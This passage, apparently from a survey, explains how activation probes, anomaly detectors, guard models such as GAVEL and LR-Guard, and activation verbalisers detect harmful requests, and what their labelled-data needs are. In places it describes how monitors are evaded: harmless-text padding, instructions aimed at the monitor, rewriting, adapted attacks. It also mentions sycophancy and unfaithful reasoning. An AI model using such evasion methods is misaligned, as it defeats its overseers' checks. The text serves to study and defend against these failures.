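where mᵢ is the benign average of the i-th number and sᵢ is its standard deviation, a measure of its usual spread. The full formula also corrects for numbers that rise and fall together.

We can try this on the invented activations from the worked case, using only the numbers for harm and obfuscation. Suppose both average 0 in the family's harmless messages, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for harm and 0.1 for obfuscation, because the child rarely asks for stories. The plain request for the presents, at (1, 0), has a distance of 5. The harmless story about the baking mouse, at (0, 1), has a distance of 10. Any threshold that catches the plain harmful request therefore flags the harmless story too.

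The builder can fix this without harmful examples by making half the benign training messages stories like the baking mouse. Obfuscation then averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ordinary messages and the baking mouse now both have a distance of 1, the story about the mouse's route has a distance of about 2.2, and the plain harmful request has a distance of about 5.1. A threshold of 2 classifies all of these correctly.

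This works because harm is now the only unusual feature left. But a real activation has thousands of numbers, and anything missing from the benign examples, such as a new language, can push a harmless message over the threshold.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on about 85,000 labelled conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of the training data. One kind was jailbreaks. Most of the others were misbehaviour by the AI model, such as lying about a failed task, so the averages don't measure how well the guard model detects harmful inputs.

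With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model caught 38.8% of the failures on average and 46.3% of the jailbreaks. Adding a Mahalanobis distance raised these figures to 44.8% and 64.7%. But the combined detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the benign data cut the false positive rate to 7.6%, and the average catch rate stayed at 44.8%. This fix needs little data, but the operator has to notice the problem first, and someone has to check that the new examples are harmless.

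The experiment also used harmful examples in two other places. The distance worked better on activations from the trained guard model than on those from a model without safety training, and the team used familiar unsafe conversations to decide how much weight to give the distance. Still, the results give some support for using anomaly detection rather than just collecting more labels, because a guard model trained on six of the kinds of failure together usually caught little more of the seventh than a set of guard models each trained with one extra kind.

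*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used no harmful training examples. Its detector uses embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a whole text, from three separate models rather than activations from the host model. It compares a prompt's nearest neighbours with those of about 40,000 safe prompts. The table shows results for one version, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful examples.

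| Harmful test set | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 17.3% |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 87.6% |

OffensEval contains offensive social media posts, whereas the safe prompts came mostly from collections of instructions for chatbots. The detector may have recognised this difference in source, as Wang's probes apparently did. On XSTest, whose unsafe prompts look like ordinary questions, the detector was only slightly better than chance.

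It did much better on one kind of disguise, harmful requests reworded as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. That is impressive for a detector trained without any attacks, but we would also need its scores on harmless questions worded the same way to know whether it was detecting the harm or just the style.

The detector's low false positive rates may also depend on the mix of prompts in the test. Two of its four measures, as the paper defines them, compare a prompt with the other prompts in the test. Without those two, the detector flagged between 21% and 35% of safe prompts on four test sets, up from under 2%. Harmful prompts are rare in ordinary traffic, so comparing incoming prompts with each other may help less there.

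Even collecting only safe examples requires someone to judge what is safe. The paper's main text lists three sources of safe prompts, but its appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Ganguly and colleagues themselves found that the preferred answers contain a lot of toxic text. When they treated those answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, no method they tried did much better than chance.

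*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) proposes a score that needs no training, based on how the host model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer. But choosing which score to compute still requires examples of both jailbreaks and benign prompts, because the paper's criterion for a good score is that it separates the two.

### Features learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a sum of patterns:

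h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, stored as a fixed list of numbers as long as h, and each a is the strength of that pattern in this activation. All but a few of the strengths are zero. Training adjusts the patterns until the sum is close to the original activation, which requires a lot of text but no labels.

Researchers hope that a single pattern, or feature, will correspond to a single idea, such as violence. A builder would then need examples only to pick out the relevant features, so a few might be enough.

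Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They trained an autoencoder with about 512,000 features on GPT-4o activations, without using text chosen for the moderation tasks. They then built detectors for harassment and violence from 2,610 expert-labelled passages.

For each passage, they recorded each feature's highest strength at any token. They ranked the features by how much the average of these values differed between passages with and without the prohibited content, then fitted a logistic regression to the top 1,000. Selecting the features and fitting the classifier therefore still require labels.

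The autoencoder probes did better than ordinary probes on the last token's activation. With plenty of labelled examples, they matched probes that read the activations after a question about the passage, but with few examples those prompted probes did better. Autoencoders therefore offer the least advantage when labelled examples are scarce. They also transferred worse from English to other languages than ordinary probes that did equally well on English.

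The features may be more useful for explaining why a message was flagged. With the largest training set, a harassment detector that used only ten features performed competitively, and a reviewer could read the names of those ten features beside a flagged message.

But a list of active features can omit the ones a model relies on to refuse harmful requests. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, found that other features can suppress these refusal features, leaving them inactive when they are most relevant. About 99% of features are inactive on any given prompt, so an auditor cannot tell from inactivity alone which ones matter. To find them, Swain and Dutta compared benign prompts with harmful prompts that the models had refused, and this again required labels.

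### Asking the host model first

An ordinary probe reads whatever the host model represents while processing a message. A prompted probe instead reads the activation after the system adds a question, which supplies part of the policy. In the birthday household, the question could be "Does this message ask where hidden presents are?"

In the OpenAI experiments, prompted probes generally needed the fewest labelled examples, and they outperformed unprompted probes most when examples were scarce. They also transferred relatively well from English to other languages. It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from stating the policy, since David and Fomin's probes gained about as much from an instruction with meaningless class names.

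A builder can also skip the probe and ask a language model directly. Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o whether each passage contained harassment or violence, then compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. This method used no labelled examples, and probes beat it only when they had enough training data. Better results may be possible, because the researchers spent little effort on the prompt's wording and did not let the model reason before answering.

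This is the best evidence against the claim that a moderation system needs many labelled harmful inputs, though labels may still have been needed earlier, when developers trained the model. The evidence also comes from familiar categories such as harassment, whose common meaning the model can learn from ordinary text. A policy with unusual exceptions needs a longer description, and the operator needs examples to check that the model applies it correctly.

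Tillman and Mossing also tried to find a direction in the activations without labels. They took the differences between pairs of prompted activations and looked for the direction along which those differences varied most. This did about as well as a prompted probe with few examples, but no better than asking the model. The method still relied partly on labels, because the researchers had balanced the two kinds of passage in the training set and used labels to decide which end of the direction meant "harmful".

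Both asking and prompted probing lose much of the probe's saving in compute, because in these experiments the system put the conversation into a new prompt, which the host model had to process again. Placing the question at the end reduces the compute needed to check several categories, since the model can process the conversation once and reuse the result for each question. Tillman and Mossing also mention informally that a much smaller moderation model trained on a larger dataset matched or slightly beat their best methods. An operator with many labelled examples may therefore prefer to train a small model.

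### Synthetic examples and a few real ones

A language model can write training examples when real ones are scarce. The study of high-stakes conversations by McKenzie and colleagues is a useful test of this, although "high-stakes" does not mean "harmful". For example, a patient's question to a chatbot about a medicine is high-stakes because a wrong answer could cause serious harm, but a moderation system has no reason to block the question.

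The team first asked GPT-4o for examples directly, but the results relied too much on telltale words. They then had it generate situations and write messages for each, varying the tone, length, language and style. They removed ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-based classifier could label too easily, which left about 8,000.

They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical records and conversations in which an AI model uses software tools. For four of these, they also tried adding a few labelled examples from the same dataset to the training data, half of them high-stakes. In a post about the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues give this learning curve:

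| Examples added from the target dataset | High-stakes examples among them | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 256 | 128 | Over 0.97 |

With 256 added examples from the target dataset, the probe beat the best language-model classifier that worked from instructions alone. Even then, a probe trained on both the synthetic examples and those from the target dataset did better than one trained only on the latter.

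This is a large gain from 128 positive examples, which GPT-4o labelled rather than people. Its labels agreed with human judgements 86.7% of the time. But the team had removed ambiguous conversations from the test datasets, so the results probably overstate how well the probe would handle borderline cases. The curve might also rise more slowly for harmful requests disguised to avoid detection.

The probe made familiar mistakes. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and jokes about serious subjects lowered its scores. It still depended on wording, despite the use of synthetic data and the effort to filter out telltale words.

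The scores were also badly calibrated. They were consistently lower than the actual probabilities, so an operator who used a threshold of 0.5 would miss more high-stakes conversations than they might expect from the AUROC.

The team avoided this problem when combining the probe with a slower classifier. They sent the classifier the conversations with scores closest to the median, rather than those with scores near 0.5. This makes sense in their test datasets because half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median should fall near the boundary between the two groups. In traffic where only one message in a thousand needs attention, the median message is an ordinary harmless one. An operator would have to choose another range of scores, and would need labelled examples from real traffic to choose it well.

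### Which uses of labels remain

These approaches mainly reduce the need for labels in finding the direction, the first of the three uses of labels. Anomaly detection can do this step without harmful examples, and asking the host model directly uses a written question instead. Autoencoder probes and prompted probes still need labelled examples, though prompted probes need fewer. Synthetic training replaces many of the real examples with generated ones, which are still labelled.

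None of the approaches fully removes the second use, setting the threshold, because benign traffic alone cannot show how many harmful requests get through.

All of these experiments still needed harmful examples for the third use, testing. Ganguly's team trained their detector without harmful examples, but tested it on up to 10,000 from each of several benchmarks.

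## Moderation systems trained to give reasons

Most of the detectors described so far return only a score. Two systems from 2026 also give reasons. GAVEL, built by Rozenfeld and colleagues, looks for named items in the host model's activations and applies written rules to them. LR-Guard is a guard model that first reaches a verdict and can then write an argument for it. Both systems learn from labelled examples, and both can give a wrong explanation for a correct verdict.

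### How GAVEL learns to recognise an element

The published version of GAVEL has 23 named items, called "cognitive elements". Seven are directives to the user, such as to click on something or buy it. The rest are tasks (writing content), behaviours (making a threat) and topics (taxation).

To train GAVEL to recognise threats, the team started with about 300 short texts written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me." They put each text into a prompt of the form "Think about making threats while revising the following" and recorded the host model's activations as it wrote the revision. This produced more accurate detectors than feeding in the bare texts or asking for a revision without naming the element. The prompt partly replaces labels, because it specifies which property of the text matters.

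GAVEL records attention outputs, the results of the step in each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. For Mistral-7B, the host model in most tests, it joins the outputs of layers 13 to 26 into one list for each token. Detectors built on these lists caught 95.5% of misuse conversations on average, compared with 82.3% for detectors built on the other main component of the same layers.

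A small neural network then reads the lists, five tokens at a time, and gives a separate probability for each element. Each of its training examples was labelled with only one element, but the network can detect several at once. In a scam conversation, for instance, it may find flattery and an attempt to build trust in the same words.

In the last step, rules combine elements with "and", "or" and "not". By default, an element counts as present if GAVEL has detected it anywhere in the conversation. The operator chooses what happens when a rule fires, such as stopping the answer or replacing it with a prepared one. Many elements describe what the host model is doing, so GAVEL will often act on an answer in progress rather than on the request alone.

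### The phishing rule

Phishing messages trick people into clicking on a link or revealing information. In readable form, GAVEL's rule against writing them is

refuse if creating content AND (directing someone to click OR to grant access OR to give personal information)

Suppose a user asks for an email that claims to come from a bank. With a threshold of 0.5 for every element, a reviewer might see this (the numbers are invented):

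| Element | Highest probability | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Creating content | 0.97 | Throughout the email |
| Click | 0.93 | "follow the link below" |
| Grant access | 0.08 | – |
| Personal information | 0.88 | "your account number" |

The first element is present, and so are two of the three alternatives, so the rule fires. The reviewer can see which words set off each detector and check them against the email. They can also work out what would have changed the decision. Removing the link would not have been enough, because the request for an account number would still satisfy the rule.

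But the rule does not mention deception. If a bakery asks for a newsletter that invites customers to click for the new opening hours, the host model is creating content that directs someone to click, which the rule as written forbids. The e-commerce scam rule has the same weakness. It requires personal information, a means of payment and any one of seven directives, all of which would also be present when a genuine shop helps a customer to pay.

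The readable rule also differs from the paper's formula for it. The formula represents "grant" with the element for telling someone to provide something, although GAVEL has a separate element for granting access. It represents the directive to give personal information with an element for the mere presence of personal data. An auditor who read only the readable version would be wrong about what the system checks.

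Searching the whole conversation for elements can also produce false matches. A user might ask for a poem and later ask how to install a printer. If the host model writes the poem and then tells the user to click "Next", its replies satisfy both halves of the phishing rule, even though the two requests are unrelated. Rozenfeld and colleagues mention searching shorter windows as an option.

Long conversations also give each detector more chances to fire wrongly. If the click detector fires wrongly on one five-token segment in a thousand, it will do so at least once in about 18% of conversations with 200 segments. If a rule also requires a second element with the same error rate, and the errors are independent, both will fire wrongly in only about 3% of these conversations. This reduction in false alarms is the main statistical reason to combine elements.

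### Results on synthetic conversations

The main test covered nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and romance scams. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations, 50 of which the team set aside for choosing thresholds, and 500 harmless conversations on related subjects. GPT-5 checked them. Rozenfeld and colleagues give these averages in their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations passed:

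| Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0% |
| Activation classifier | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |
| CAST | 0.68 | 0.59 | 60% |

CAST compares activations with a single learned direction. The low score of OpenAI's service is weak evidence about its quality, because the service has its own policy and the test included kinds of misuse, such as election propaganda, that it apparently does not check for.

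The activation classifier is the most informative comparison. It reads the same attention outputs as GAVEL, but it learned the nine kinds of misuse directly from 9,000 misuse conversations. It wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged none. The team concludes that detectors trained on broad misuse data pick up irrelevant patterns. That may be right, but the team describes only malicious conversations in the classifier's training data. The prompt-injection experiments by Kale and Vishwanath showed how much matched benign examples can reduce false alarms, so adding such examples might have closed the gap.

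GAVEL's false positive rate is also less certain than it appears in the table. For the e-commerce rule, it is 0% in the paper's main results, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the comparison of attention outputs with other internal numbers. For the racism rule, the corresponding rates are 0%, 2% and 9%.

GAVEL lost its advantage on harmless conversations when it was tested on chats that the team had not written itself. It flagged 8.8% of a sample from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, and 0.8% of a sample from DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, while the activation classifier flagged 3% and 0%. A rate of 8.8% would be too high for an operator who refused every flagged message.

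GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so a shared style may have made detection easier. Another experiment used outside datasets, and an automated tool wrote the elements and rules. GAVEL caught 76% of the phishing examples and between 91% and 98% of those in three other categories. These results are more independent, but the team reports no false positive rates for them.

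### Rewritten and translated conversations

GPT-4 was a stronger text-based baseline than the commercial moderation services because the researchers specified what it should detect. They compared it with GAVEL on the original misuse conversations and on three altered versions. The table shows the share each detected, averaged over the nine kinds of misuse.

| Conversations | GAVEL | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
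| Original | 94% | 94% |
| Mixed with harmless text | 94% | 23% |
| With instructions aimed at the monitor | 94% | 56% |
| Rewritten to avoid detection | 95% | 84% |

On the original conversations, reading activations did not improve detection. The large differences come from two alterations that favour GAVEL. Adding harmless text cannot remove an element that GAVEL has already detected, and adding instructions to the monitor has no effect on a classifier that does not follow instructions. GPT-4 was also an old model by 2026, and the team had access to GPT-5, which they used to check their data.

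GAVEL's lead was smaller on rewriting, the fairest of the three tests. It caught 71% of the tax scams, while GPT-4 caught 91%. GAVEL's rule for tax scams requires a threat, so a rewritten scam that sounds polite may no longer satisfy it.

None of the attacks was designed to defeat GAVEL's own detectors. Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that someone might achieve a harmful goal without activating the relevant elements. They expect this to be difficult, because a scam without threats, for example, would be less effective, but they leave the question to future work. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a probe on Vicuna blocked none of the prompts adapted to it, which is a reason to test GAVEL against adapted attacks before relying on it.

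The translation test used detectors that had learned their elements only from English texts. The team tried them on four kinds of misuse in three languages. The detectors caught 84% to 92% of the misuse in English, 90% to 98% in Spanish and 83% to 96% in Mandarin, and flagged at most 2% of the harmless conversations. This suggests that the elements do not depend on particular English words, although these conversations too were apparently synthetic.

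### What the design does to the need for examples

GAVEL replaces large collections of misuse examples with a small set of texts for each element. Its 23 sets of 300 short texts total 6,900, compared with the 9,000 whole conversations used for the activation classifier. Most of these texts, such as those telling someone to click a button or discussing tax, are harmless by themselves. The exceptions include threats and hate speech, which a person or program still has to write and label.

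The sets are also reusable. For example, the element for making a threat appears in the rules against racist content, anti-LGBTQ content and tax scams. An operator can therefore add a rule built from existing elements without collecting new training texts or retraining the detector. This takes less work than using a probe that needs a new dataset whenever the policy changes.

The team still needed whole harmful conversations, using 450 to help set the thresholds and another 900 to test the rules. An operator who writes a new rule needs similar conversations, because the accuracy of the individual elements does not show whether the rule catches what the policy forbids.

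The approach also suits some harms better than others. A scam can be broken into mostly innocent parts because the harm lies in combining them, but a request for dangerous technical instructions may not divide this way. If the instructions themselves are forbidden, GAVEL's builders would need examples of them to create an element for them, just as anyone else building a detector would.

### Is a fired rule a reason?

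GAVEL decides using the same elements that it reports, so a reviewer can see which elements caused a rule to fire. The names of the elements are less reliable. An element called "threat" is the output of a neural network trained to recognise activations recorded while the host model revised threatening sentences. The network might also respond to stern legal language, and the reviewer could not tell from the report what had triggered it.

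A correct verdict can come with a false reason, because different elements can satisfy the same rule. The romance scam rule requires emotional engagement, an attempt to build trust or pose as a human, and any one of eight further elements. GAVEL could catch a romance scam by detecting an instruction to buy something when the scammer had actually asked the victim to download something. This would count as a success in the main test, which scores decisions about whole conversations, but the reviewer would receive a false reason.

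The comparison with GPT-4 hints that GAVEL's detectors don't detect exactly what their names describe. The rule against election propaganda requires only "creating content" and "electoral politics", so an impartial voter guide would also satisfy it. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations when given the rule definitions, and none without them. GAVEL, which applies the same rule mechanically, flagged only 1%. GPT-4 may have applied the definitions badly, or GAVEL's detectors may instead respond to something narrower than their names suggest, such as a partisan tone. In that case, GAVEL's decisions would be better than the rule as written, but the stated reason would be incomplete.

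An operator could check this by having people mark the elements in a sample of flagged conversations and comparing their marks with GAVEL's. The comparison would give an error rate for each element in a rule, which a reviewer needs to judge how far to trust the rule when it fires.

### LR-Guard: two readings of the same request

LR-Guard is meant to produce something closer to an argument. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes it as a guard model that compares a harmless reading of a request with a harmful one before classifying the request.

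It learned this from an earlier guard model called ARBITER, which writes its reasoning out in full. For the story about the mouse's route, ARBITER might first write that the child wants a bedtime story, then write that the child wants to find the hidden presents, and then compare the two interpretations. It then gives its verdict and lists the words that make the request unsafe.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, had Llama-3.1-8B write all three texts for each training prompt without showing it the correct label, so the arguments began as the model's own guesses. They then trained the same model to reproduce the texts and to give the verdicts and unsafe phrases recorded in labelled datasets. The training also pulled the model's internal representation of the comparison towards whichever reading matched the correct label.

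Considering both readings seems to help mainly with unfamiliar data. A version trained in the same way but with ordinary one-sided reasoning did slightly better than ARBITER on two of three familiar test sets. But ARBITER did better in all six tests on other datasets, by 0.1 to 4.2 points of F1.

Writing so much text is slow, so LR-Guard replaces it with 32 special tokens: eight for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and sixteen for the comparison. The model processes them all at once, and training makes its activations at these positions resemble ARBITER's activations when it wrote the corresponding texts. On the team's hardware, LR-Guard took about half a second to produce a verdict with the unsafe phrases, compared with 9.8 seconds for ARBITER. A second trained component can write out the reasoning on request, which brings the total to 2.8 seconds.

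These activations come from LR-Guard itself, which runs on its own copy of Llama-3.1-8B regardless of which model it protects. An auditor therefore cannot learn from its explanations, or from those of other guard models, how the protected model interpreted the request.

LR-Guard depends on labelled harmful inputs as much as other guard models do. Its F1 scores were between 83.7 and 88.9 on test prompts from the same datasets as its training data. But the version trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 40% of the benign prompts in AEGIS 2.0, compared with about 6% of those in WildGuardMix. Training a model to give reasons also requires more labelling, because each harmful prompt in the training data needs its unsafe phrases marked as well as a classification.

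### Did anyone test whether the reasoning is true?

The component that writes out LR-Guard's reasoning learned to reproduce ARBITER's texts, and Islam and colleagues scored it mainly by how closely it did so. Its average scores for similarity in meaning were between 0.83 and 0.89, out of a maximum of 1. These scores show that LR-Guard can imitate ARBITER's arguments, but not that LR-Guard's verdicts, or even ARBITER's, were based on them. Both papers cite earlier work which found that a model's written reasoning can look plausible without reflecting how it reached its answer.

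One annotator also compared 100 reconstructions with the originals. All three texts kept the teacher's essential reasoning in 72 cases. The conclusion of the reconstructed comparison agreed with LR-Guard's verdict in 85 cases. In the other 15, a reviewer who asked for the reasoning would have received an argument that did not support the decision. That contradiction would be easier to notice than a fluent argument for the right verdict on the wrong grounds.

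Another experiment tested whether the 32 tokens affect the decision by replacing the activations at those positions with ones from another prompt. LR-Guard generally became less confident in the correct verdict when the other prompt had the opposite label, and more confident on average when it had the same label. The hidden states therefore influence the verdict, which we don't know to be true of many written explanations. The experiment did not measure the reconstructed text.

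The component that writes the text can see the original request as well as the hidden states, so it could produce a convincing argument about the mouse story from the request alone. One could test this directly by swapping the hidden states, leaving the request unchanged and asking for the reasoning. If the text still discussed the two readings in the same way, it would not reflect what the hidden states contained. General-purpose activation verbalisers have the same problem.

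The unsafe phrases are easier to check. Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER's verdicts depend on the phrases it cites. A moderator could test this in any guard model that cites phrases by deleting one and resubmitting the request. LR-Guard's cited phrases matched those marked in the test data with F1 scores of 62 to 78, so it often cited too much or too little. Disguised requests are likely to be the hardest case. In the mouse story, "wrapping paper" and "route" are both innocent, and a list of unsafe phrases can't show that the harm comes from asking for them together.

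## Models that describe activations in words, and tests of what they say

An activation verbaliser describes the host model's activations in words, so a moderator could learn from it about something that nobody had thought to look for. GAVEL, by contrast, can report only the elements that its builders chose in advance, and LR-Guard explains its own activations rather than those of the model it protects.

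Nobody can tell by looking at an activation whether a description of it is true, so the two main designs rely on other training signals. Activation oracles are trained on questions with known answers, while natural language autoencoders are trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

### Training on questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a copy of the host model, further trained to answer questions about activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt developed the approach, called LatentQA, and used it in 2024 to answer questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, on a wider range of tasks.

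The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the system adds the host model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

Here |h| is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The scaling makes the added activation as long as the oracle's own, so neither dominates the other. The remaining layers process the result as usual, and the oracle writes its answer.

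Each training step makes the correct answer more probable, so the builders have to know the correct answer. They cannot get it from the activation. Karvonen and colleagues got it from the text that produced the activation, or from what they knew about that text. Their million or so examples were of three kinds:

| Training data | Example question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which a chatbot follows a hidden instruction | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction |
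| Seven existing collections of labelled texts | "Is this statement true?" | The collection's label |
| Ordinary documents and conversations | What were the previous ten tokens? | The text itself |

If the builders guessed the tone of a conversation instead of taking it from the instruction, the oracle would learn to repeat their guesses. It would also learn to repeat any wrong labels in the second kind of data. The third kind needs no labelling because the neighbouring words are always available, so the builders can make as many examples as they want.

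A builder could add harmful and benign requests to the second kind, with the question "Does this request break the rule on presents?" But someone who knows the policy would have to supply the answers, just as they would supply the labels for a probe.

In all three kinds of training data, the text or its source determines the answer. But a moderator may want to know something that neither provides, such as what the host model has worked out but not written. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on this with 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that used the model's internals. The researchers also warn that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low.

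### Recovering the words instead of reading the state

An oracle can answer many questions by working out which words surrounded the activation and then reasoning about them. Researchers call this text inversion. From an activation in the story about the mouse's route, the oracle might recover "wrapping paper" and guess that the child is looking for presents. The guess would be correct, but a guard model could have made it by reading the story. An auditor also couldn't learn from it whether the host model had made the connection.

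Asking about something the text does not contain can rule this out. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. For the open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of the host model. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. The name alone did not reveal these details, so the oracles must have found some of them in the activations, but they missed most of them.

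Another control keeps the words the same and changes what came before them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) responds to earlier tests on safety tasks, one of which used this control. In that test, the host model worked on problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact, and the oracle read the host model's activations at neutral phrases that fitted either kind of problem. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. In another earlier test, about half of the oracle's answers were vague or generic.

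To discourage text inversion, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the host model's written reasoning into two parts and write new training questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle received only activations from the first part. The team also gave it activations from five adjacent layers, trained it on more text written by the host model, and increased the strength of the added activations.

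On the team's own set of tests, where 0 is chance, these changes raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The answers became more specific, but Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently. Further training on particular tasks did not make the oracles better than a simple linear probe, so an operator who wants a yes or no about one category of harm has little reason to use an oracle instead of a probe.

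Bauer and colleagues also argue that some earlier tests underestimated oracles. On one test of sycophancy (the host model changing its answer to please the user), the original oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. When they compared how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No", its AUROC was 0.83. Probes have the same threshold problem. This problem does not fully explain the earlier results, because the earlier sycophancy test also measured AUROC and got only 0.60 with the activations from the whole answer.

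A moderator can reduce invented answers by asking the model the same question several times and discarding inconsistent results. On a secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. At that rate, a moderator would have no explanation for most flagged messages.

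### Training on whether the activation can be rebuilt

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), which describes how to train two models together without a correct answer for each activation. Both are made from the host model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and describes the activation in text. The reconstructor then tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone.

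If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the loss is

L = average of |h − ĥ|²

We compute |h − ĥ|² by subtracting each number in ĥ from the corresponding number in h, squaring the differences and adding them up. In the worked example with three-number activations, the story about the mouse's route had the activation (0.4, 0, 1). If the reconstructor produced (0.3, 0, 0.8) from the description, the error would be 0.01 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.05. The real system first scales every activation to the same length.

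An error of 0.05 means little without a comparison, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L/L₀

L₀ is the error from ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation. If that average were (0.2, 0, 0.4), the error for the mouse story would be 0.04 + 0 + 0.36 = 0.40. For this one example, the FVE would be 1 − 0.05/0.40, or about 0.88. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that using the descriptions was no better than guessing the average.

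Both models learn from the same error. The reconstructor is trained by regression, which adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of one activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions.

When the researchers started with plain copies of the host model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. They therefore began with a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which joint training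 then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The design therefore depends on examples written in advance, though not on verified facts about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. They add a penalty that keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had after the warm start, because the loss itself does not require the descriptions to be readable or true.

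### Themes and invented details

One of the team's experiments shows that the descriptions can capture information the host model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line suggested that Claude was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the description to match. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to Claude's activation. When this difference was large enough, Claude stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", although the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

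The descriptions were much less reliable about details, such as names and quotations, than about the theme of a text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser's description included a source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

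Joint training improved reconstruction, as measured by FVE, but the share of false claims stayed roughly constant. On a set of classification questions, the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model with the full text would probably score highly on all of their tests of this kind, so these scores are not a reason to prefer activations to text.

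Asking a direct question may not be safer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalisers into oracles, which answer questions, and found that small changes in a question's wording could move scores by ten points either way. In one test, the host model had received a request about bypassing electronic locks, and an oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They suspect that a question gives an oracle something to build a false answer around. If a moderator asks whether the child is looking for presents, "yes" is an easy guess, so an unprompted description that mentions presents is better evidence.

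The compute needed to generate these descriptions also limits how a moderation system could use them. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation at one layer for a 1,000-token message would produce about 500,000 tokens. An operator could do this for a few flagged messages but not for all traffic. The operator could use a probe to select which messages and tokens to describe.

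### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the training method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to recover the activation, but the description could still be wrong about what the activation represents or does.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, draft dated October 2026) tests a version of this objection. Denamganaï took activations from Qwen2.5-7B in 40 conversations and treated the verbaliser's description of each as true. For each conversation, he compared this description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each description, and the description whose rebuilt activation was closer to the real one won. The description treated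 as true won all 320 comparisons.

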